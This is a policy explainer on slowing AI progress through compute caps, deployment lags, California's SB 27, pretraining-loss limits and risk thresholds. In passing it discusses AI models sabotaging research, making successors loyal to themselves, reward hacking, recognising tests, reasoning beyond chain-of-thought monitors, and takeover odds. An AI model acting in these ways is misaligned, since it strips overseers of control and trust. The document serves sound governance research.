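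To hold research at 15 units, the regulator would have to lower the cap to 7.5 percent after six months and 3.75 percent after a year, or it could limit the amount directly. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on total research compute as the first in a set of layered restrictions. A hard cap would also remove the incentive for a company to buy more chips for its customers in order to get a larger research allowance. Under a 15 percent rule, a company with a million chips may use 150,000 for research, while a company with 100,000 may use only 15,000.

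A share cap therefore doesn't limit what a developer can eventually build. It keeps danger below a chosen level only if people use the delay to add a stronger safeguard. Larsen and Dean accept this. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

### Holding new models back from research

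A deployment lag is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model in its own AI research. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of about nine months. A developer that finished a model on January 1 could sell it immediately but could not use it to help build a successor until October. The lag interrupts the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. It also delays any chance for a model to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

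*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a forum post by Lifland and Dean, finds the two rules about equally valuable, with caps perhaps slightly better. The post favours combining them because a cap slows progress immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when AI does most of the research. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

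A lag, like a cap, would require compute accounts. An auditor would have to confirm that the company isn't running the new model on unreported chips, and that no research reaches the company through models it has released to outsiders or through another company's models.

### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is one of its sponsors. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the bill is still a proposal and that the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027.

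The fullest analysis comes from Lifland and colleagues, supporters who have advised the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors. They write that one of the bill's criteria for covering a developer is $1 billion a year in research spending, which includes staff pay as well as compute. The cap would begin on April 1, 2027, and cover training, experiments and AI agents.

The bill also contains a deployment lag, during which the developer may train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research. The lag restarts whenever the developer changes the model's parameters. The legislature has not yet set the percentage for the cap or the length of the lag, so nobody can calculate how much the bill would slow progress. Lifland and colleagues think a slowdown of a year or so would be quite optimistic.

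From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could restrict the pace of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. These adjustments could offset growth in compute. In the earlier example, the office would have to cut the cap by about 29 percent each quarter to keep research at 15 units.

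Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, but independent verification would begin only on October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit them. With compute doubling every six months, the example developer's research compute would be twice its original level by that date.

Lifland and colleagues mainly criticize the cap and the lag for covering only work with models trained above 10^25 FLOP. A developer could automate its research with smaller models. They think methods already improve so fast that a new model just under the limit can outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. The spending test also counts only research on models above the limit, so a company might avoid the bill's duties altogether. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

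They also object that each developer may choose how to measure its compute. The bill counts operations, and many chips perform about twice as many per second in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one. If a company divides identical chips equally between research in 16-bit and customer service in 8-bit, research takes half the chip time but only a third of the operations. The company could then report 33 percent instead of 50 without changing how it uses its chips.

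Outsourcing is another gap. A startup could do AI research with a covered developer's newest model, with no lag and without using any of the developer's allowance. The results might then reach the developer. The penalties, which are only civil, may also be too weak to deter this. Fines can reach the greater of $1 million or a percentage of global revenue per violation per day, but the bill leaves that percentage blank as well.

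Lifland and colleagues also worry that the bill will come too late. One member of their group sees a 50% chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would begin. Federal law could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

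### Doubts from outside the project

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports building the means to slow AI but considers limits on inputs "fairly easy to game". Leicht would combine them with safety standards that developers must meet before continuing and with direct limits on the speed of progress. The risk of gaming is the most serious challenge to a share cap as a fixed limit. A share cap requires someone to count operations, as a cap on a training run does, and also to judge the purpose of thousands of jobs, starting with the company that wants to do more research. An experiment that makes a model more reliable, for instance, may serve safety, customers and capabilities at once. Audits can reduce this problem, but SB 27 would delay them for a year and a half.

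Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, collected early reactions to SB 27 and found several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in favour. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supported other parts of the bill but shared the worry about fractional compute caps. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because research may soon accelerate sharply, but would not have endorsed something like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. It may also be unnecessary to cut research. In an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), taking compute for safety only from customers reduced the chance of catastrophe almost as much as the best of the tested rules that also cut research.

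Others fear that an American slowdown would let China catch up. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the work. A share cap wouldn't reduce the number of American chips, but it would shrink the American lead in research. If both countries now spend 60 percent of their compute on research and only American companies cut to 15 percent, the United States would go from having about nine times as much research compute as China to just over twice as much. Competing companies also split the American total, while China might pool its chips in a single project, as Parrack notes in listing objections. The largest American developer could then have less research compute than its Chinese rival.

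## Limits on pretraining loss

Caps on training runs and on research share restrict what goes into a model, but they don't account for how much a developer gets out of the same chips, which has grown quickly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute required in 2019 to get the same result. The experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP each, so the figures for frontier models may differ.

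A limit on pretraining loss would capture these gains because loss falls whenever a model gets better at predicting text, whether the developer used more chips, cleaner data or a better method. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on such limits. A compute cap would miss most of the progress that comes from breakthroughs in training algorithms. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of these breakthroughs could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

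### How to calculate loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Only one of those probabilities counts, the one it gave to "chocolate". Repeating this for each token in a test text and averaging the negative logarithms gives the cross-entropy loss:

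loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens the model had to predict, and each p is the probability it gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e^loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, and their average, the loss, is 1.00. The perplexity is e^1.00, or about 2.7, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.8 and the other two tokens the same probabilities as before, its loss would be 0.77 and its perplexity 2.2.

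That small improvement is about as large as the one OpenAI has made since 2022. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company measures loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics when loss fell to about 0.76.

### Common limits until monitoring improves

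Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, prediction error should track general ability better than any list of tests does. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, describes three practical advantages of loss: it keeps falling after models have reached the top of ordinary benchmarks, it may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, and a developer can measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

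Based on recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the central passage. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects today's methods of checking models to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

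To become a rule, Pachocki's proposal would need a number for the first limit and a definite milestone for lifting it. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and he offers the monitoring milestone only as an example. Several OpenAI employees told early critics that the company wasn't making a specific proposal yet. The idea still improves on most compute caps in one respect, because the limit would end when somebody had built a particular safeguard, whereas the draft treaties would end theirs on broad conditions such as expert consensus.

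*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Different companies' loss figures are hard to compare. Evaluators can't tell from a loss figure which dangerous abilities to test for. Loss doesn't reflect progress made outside pretraining. And nobody knows how low loss can go, though it can never reach zero because some text is unpredictable even in principle.

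Eliezer Yudkowsky went further on dangerous abilities, remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A loss limit would therefore start with the same difficulty as a compute cap, though it would not loosen as pretraining methods improved.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI published figures for 13 models along with the essay, and METR analysed them two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR gives a range of four to ten.

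The change of pace matters a great deal when choosing a limit. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 by November. At the faster rate, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range within two and a half months of that model and pass its lower end after four. At the old rate, this would have taken 17 to 28 months.

It isn't clear that the faster rate will last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and put idle compute to use, all within a few months. That would make the drop in loss a one-time gain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation. It also relays concerns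 that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation from December 5, which is that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss, and how much OpenAI's models have relied on it, relative to lower loss, has varied over time. If METR is right, a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

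### What a loss limit would have allowed

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The main objection to using pretraining loss as a limit is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

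The evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The capability scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. All three had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Over longer periods, loss and score do move together, which gives Pachocki's side some support. GPT-6.2 Astra has by far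 the lowest loss and by far the highest score in the table.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a loss limit would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted the capability index to the pretrained model's loss and the finished model's release date. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent.

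If that result carries over to the leading companies, a loss limit would at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does. The developers of the models in the sample were free to improve pretraining, and developers who weren't would presumably put more money and talent into other improvements. Larsen, Lifland and Westover find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. In that case, even a strict limit that took effect tomorrow and was never broken would not cap the danger. Using a loss limit to bound risk would require knowing how capable anyone could ever make a model at the permitted loss, and so far developers have kept finding ways to make such models more capable.

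### Which stage of training is more dangerous

Kaplan goes further and argues that a limit on pretraining alone could make AI less safe, because companies would apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one mistakenly rewards the wrong behaviour, intense training amplifies the mistake, and the model may learn to chase scores instead of doing what people want. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has traced some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

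Kaplan also published the results of an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The stronger the pretrained model, the better the finished one behaved. Kaplan rightly calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at noticing tests, so its score may only reflect better behaviour when it detected one. The audit also covered only four models from one company, all trained in much the same way, so it can't show what would happen if a developer combined a weak pretrained model with extreme reinforcement learning, which is the case at issue.

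Pachocki fears that models will become harder to monitor as their pretraining loss falls. A model with lower loss can do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI has found that the range of tasks its models can do this way grows as loss falls. It also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts these findings but expects monitors to improve as well, since developers can build them from the same stronger models. There is little evidence yet to settle the disagreement, and the case for limiting pretraining depends on Pachocki's argument.

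Kaplan would use loss as an early warning rather than set a limit on it, and would also track capability scores after all training has finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much people still take part in that research. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access much like an employee's, and test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting such evaluators. Kaplan also supports a deployment lag, but of days rather than the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested.

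This package covers more of the danger than loss does, but it isn't a fixed limit. Somebody would have to weigh the capability scores against the monitoring tests and decide whether the company may continue. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essays don't mention outside checks, so Kaplan's reply is more concrete on that subject.

### Comparing companies and gaming the number

OpenAI's best released model has a loss of 0.761, and Anthropic's best, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. This gap doesn't mean that Anthropic is far ahead, because each company tests its models on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. If the industry adopted a limit of 0.70 and each company measured loss on its own code, Anthropic would have been in breach since March 2023, when Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313.

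Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, add a second distortion. In the earlier example, the better model predicted three tokens with a loss of 0.77. Suppose another company's tokenizer splits "chocolate" in two, and the model gives the pair the same combined probability of 0.8. The negative logarithms still total 2.30, but they are now averaged over four tokens, so the loss drops to 0.58 even though the model is no better at predicting the sentence. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a naive per-token limit first.

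Dividing by characters instead of tokens easily fixes this problem. Both versions of the example then come to 0.105 per character, counting spaces. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could also easily build a shared test set. It would have to stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train on it.

Differences in training data are harder to remove. Patel and Han refused to compare their own models by loss because a model does best on text that resembles its training data. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a related doubt about OpenAI's curve, because recent models train on more code and a test made of code may therefore overstate their ability. Ivanov's results are mildly reassuring. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result.

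A binding limit would also give companies a reason to make their loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z because it assigns probability zero to any token containing one. Since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text would give the model infinite loss, even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but Kaplan describes subtler ones. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or format the training data so that the test looks unfamiliar. It could also move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit doesn't apply.

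None of this would cost the company much, because customers don't pay for low loss. The company would lose more by making a finished model score badly on capability tests, since it would have to either sell a worse product or lie. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, then briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. Some cases would still be ambiguous. For example, a company might have honest reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which would raise their loss on the standard measure.

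Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. Both may be right. If so, the limit needs an auditor with full access to the training process, which takes away some of the simplicity that makes a single number attractive.

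### What builds up under each limit

An overhang is unused compute, methods or capability that builds up under a limit and allows a jump when the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. However, the limits differ in what they leave unused.

| Limit on | What builds up | What the developer can do when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Better training methods and data | Use all of them in the next training run |
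| Share of compute for research | Chips doing other work | Move the chips back to research |
| Use of new models in research | Finished models that are waiting | Put them to work on research |

Under a loss limit, a company can keep looking for better methods and has a strong incentive to do so. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, the company would have an unused ninefold gain when a two-year limit ended. A research-share cap slows the discovery of better methods. When the cap ends, the company can move its chips back to research at once, but it still has to make the discoveries. After a deployment lag, the increase comes in smaller steps, one model at a time.

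A rival that stole two years of unused research could train a model beyond the limit before the company that did the research was allowed to. Stein-Perlman thinks such a theft would probably end the slowdown.

OpenAI's history may include an example of an overhang being released. If gw's explanation of the 2026 figures is correct, two years of unused pretraining research and spare compute produced a sevenfold acceleration within months, even though no legal limit was in place. The size of the jump after a real loss limit ended would depend on how much progress companies had still made while it was in force. Pachocki's version would leave a smaller overhang than a general limit on capability, because companies could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

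### Reasons to support it anyway

Larsen, Lifland and Westover rank a loss limit below their own group's proposals but still want companies to adopt it. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before. Progress may also never jump, since governments could keep the limit in place or lift it gradually. They expect that people would notice blatant gaming and could amend the standard in response. In their view, progress outside pretraining makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, provided that the limit doesn't crowd out better rules. They think the first shared standard would more likely make the next one easier, and that companies could add limits on reinforcement learning later.

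The weakest part of this case is the assumption that a first limit would not crowd out a better one. Companies that had accepted a limit with a large gap might well cite it as grounds for refusing a second. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and judge the benefits to be larger, without offering evidence either way. Their support also depends on having a reasonable third party to adjudicate, and Pachocki's essay doesn't name one. They would be much more enthusiastic if the standard also limited research into better pretraining methods. That would shrink the overhang, but regulators would again have to look inside a company and decide what each research project is for.

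## The case for governing by estimated risk

The limits described so far apply to a developer's chips or to how well its models predict text. But people worry about deaths, economic damage and losing control of AI, and compute is only one of the causes. The argument for governing by estimated risk is that a rule should address those harms directly.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes training compute as a stand-in for capability, and capability as a stand-in for risk. A rule based on either can forbid safe models and allow dangerous ones. As earlier examples showed, a compute cap can forbid a harmless protein model and allow an efficiently trained model that helps people make weapons. A rule based on accurate risk estimates would allow the first and forbid the second.

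Governing by estimated risk would also take safeguards into account. Under a compute cap, the developer imagined earlier would get no credit for cutting its estimated risk by vetting customers. Capability thresholds account for safeguards better, but only roughly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer may add safeguards when a model crosses such a threshold, but can't show that they are sufficient, because nobody has measured the risk.

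Lifland and colleagues, who proposed the research-share cap, think a well-run system of risk assessments would be better still. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to it. A share cap would only slow the company's research, whereas a risk limit would give it a reason to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem. A compute limit would also penalize a company for choosing a safer kind of AI that needed ten times as much computation. Finally, a constant share cap gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak. Lifland and colleagues would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research.

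Risk estimates also let regulators compare dangers. If analysts express the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars, a regulator can hold both to the same standard. Capability thresholds for hacking and biology might permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing.

### Multiplying probabilities

A very simple estimate for the misuse of AI multiplies three probabilities:

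P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse given capability) × P(harm given misuse)

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 0.05 chance that someone misuses the ability if it exists, and a 0.02 chance that the misuse causes a catastrophe. The estimated risk of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. This estimate accounts for safeguards, since one that halves the chance of misuse also halves the estimated risk.

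Errors in the inputs multiply as well. If each input is three times too low, the true values are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.06, and the true risk is 0.54 percent, 27 times the estimate of 0.02 percent. Under a threshold of 0.1 percent, the developer would go ahead even though the true risk was above the threshold. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but an analyst who underestimates AI in general may well set all three inputs too low.

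*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and severity. A scenario is a chain of events leading from a hazard, such as an AI model's skill at hacking, to a specific harm. Analysts can work forwards from the hazard, branching wherever a safeguard might hold or fail, or backwards from the harm to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then estimate the probability of each step from incident records, tests of the AI model and expert judgment. The AI model's score on a capability test is therefore only one input to the risk estimate.

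There is no standard method for modelling AI risk yet. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### A model of ransomware attacks

Murray and colleagues, led by the AI risk group SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. One model covers gangs that break into small companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. It has four factors: the number of gangs, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.

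Without AI, the model assumes 10 gangs that each make 200 attacks a year. An attack succeeds 6.4 percent of the time and costs the victim about $0.8 million. Most of that is the cost of recovery, and the rest is the average ransom, allowing for the roughly 70 percent of victims who don't pay. The yearly damage is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The 6.4 percent is the product of the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. For the stage in which the gang encrypts the victim's files, the team chose 80 percent, partly because one source reports that 58 percent of backups fail during recovery. As a check, they scaled up the model's ransom income to cover all the ransomware criminals they estimate are active, which gave about $600 million a year. Victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024, according to the analytics company Chainalysis.

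No records show how much AI improves each stage, so the team invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to give estimates, and nine accepted. The specialists considered tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For an AI able to do each task, they estimated quantities such as how many gangs there would be and how often each would attack. For every quantity they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again separately. This procedure is a form of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from each other's arguments while still giving their own answers.

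The team also had to account for dependence between steps. Suppose a gang can break into half of all company networks, and could take control of half of all networks once inside. Its overall success rate is probably higher than 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent, because companies that are easy to break into probably have weak defences inside as well. If the gang takes control of 80 percent of the networks it enters, the rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent. The specialists therefore estimated the chance of each stage assuming the previous one had succeeded. The team recorded these links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each probability depends on the ones that feed into it. Jackson and colleagues note that analysts can update such a network when new test results or incidents arrive.

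To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times with different experts and draws, producing a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single number. Using only one expert's answers each time preserves any connection between them. For example, someone who expects more attacks may also expect each one to do more damage.

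A single scenario required 50 estimates from each specialist, so the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts for the other eight. It also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, and the published dollar figures for that scenario come from them:

| AI available to the gangs | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
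| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to do the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high figure for 2025 models is about 200 times the low one. The range may still be too low, because the human specialists expected much larger increases from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the model more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack AI helps most.

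The model doesn't yet account for safeguards, although their effect is a large part of the case for risk estimates. It assumes that gangs have unrestricted access to the AI, since determined attackers could get around the safeguards of the time. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gains this access. The model also leaves out any improvement in companies' defences. SaferAI intends the method for every systemic risk in the EU code, including loss of control, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), but has tested it most thoroughly on cyberattacks.

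### A model of biological attacks

Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that experts on biological weapons have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the chance that one person or a very small group could cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. The risk model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

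Righetti then asked what would happen if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped attackers with planning. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

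| Estimate | Without AI help | With AI help, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

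Righetti values the additional 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' central estimates are close to Righetti's, but they were responding to Righetti's analysis, so the agreement is weaker evidence than separate studies would be. All the estimates have very wide ranges. Still, the model turns the result of a laboratory trial into an estimate that a government can weigh against other dangers, which a compute total doesn't provide.

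### What a risk threshold should decide

A risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues define it, can be a single pair of likelihood and severity, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths. Regulators in other industries more often set several pairs and require that events with more deaths be less likely.

A developer could use a risk threshold directly, by comparing it with a risk estimate before each major decision. Koessler and colleagues recommend mainly using the threshold indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. The regulator or developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then use a risk model to work out which capability would push the risk past that level, and which safeguards would bring it back down. From then on, the developer tests for that capability.

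For example, suppose a government accepts at most a 0.5 percent yearly chance of this kind of epidemic. On Righetti's figures, the chance would be 1.0 percent if AI reached the capability in Righetti's scenario, so that capability would become the threshold. A developer whose model crossed it would need safeguards that at least halved the risk. For each release, the developer's staff would have to find out how many more graduates could make a virus with the model's help, which a controlled trial can measure, but they wouldn't have to estimate a new probability.

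Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle but find risk estimates much less certain than the results of capability tests. Estimating risk is hard because AI has caused few incidents to learn from, and because companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack and how. Koessler and colleagues would therefore let risk estimates inform capability thresholds without determining them, and would give the estimates more weight as they become more reliable.

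This compromise gives up part of the original argument, because a capability threshold can account only for the safeguards its designers considered and can miss dangers they didn't foresee. Koessler and colleagues therefore also want developers to consider risk estimates directly, as one factor among several. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds the risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could then block the release.

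Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check the estimates, or having a different assessor estimate each step of a scenario. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the overall estimate towards a desired answer.

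A threshold also has to specify what it covers. Righetti's model leaves out attacks by states, so a limit on the risk it measures should be stricter than a limit on all biological attacks. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that AI causes. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers disagree about the baseline for measuring that increase. If three companies had equally dangerous models and each compared its own with the other two, all three could report that they had added almost no risk.

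Developers haven't yet widely adopted thresholds of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 10 percent on quantitative risk tolerance because its capability thresholds came with no probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

### A ceiling of 1 percent a month

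Lifland and colleagues go further than Koessler and colleagues and would use risk estimates directly to decide whether a company may continue. Their example is a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, meaning a 1 percent chance that the company's work leads to humanity permanently losing control to AI and possibly going extinct.

The government would appoint several outside organisations and give them the same access to each company that its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the risk over a specific future period, because measuring an irreversible disaster after it happens is no use. A weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, would determine whether the company was within the ceiling. If three equally weighted assessors estimated 0.2, 0.5 and 2.9 percent, the average would be 1.2 percent, and the company would have to reduce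 its risk even though two of the three thought it was well within the ceiling.

A risk of 1 percent a month comes to 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 percent a year. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance that at least one caused the disaster within a year would be 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30 percent. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this is enormously high by the standards of aviation, where the American regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

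They chose the 1 percent figure by asking what the United States could achieve alone. In their example, AI developed at full speed takes 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They suppose regulation could lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk per month for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or 42 percent, which is close to that target.

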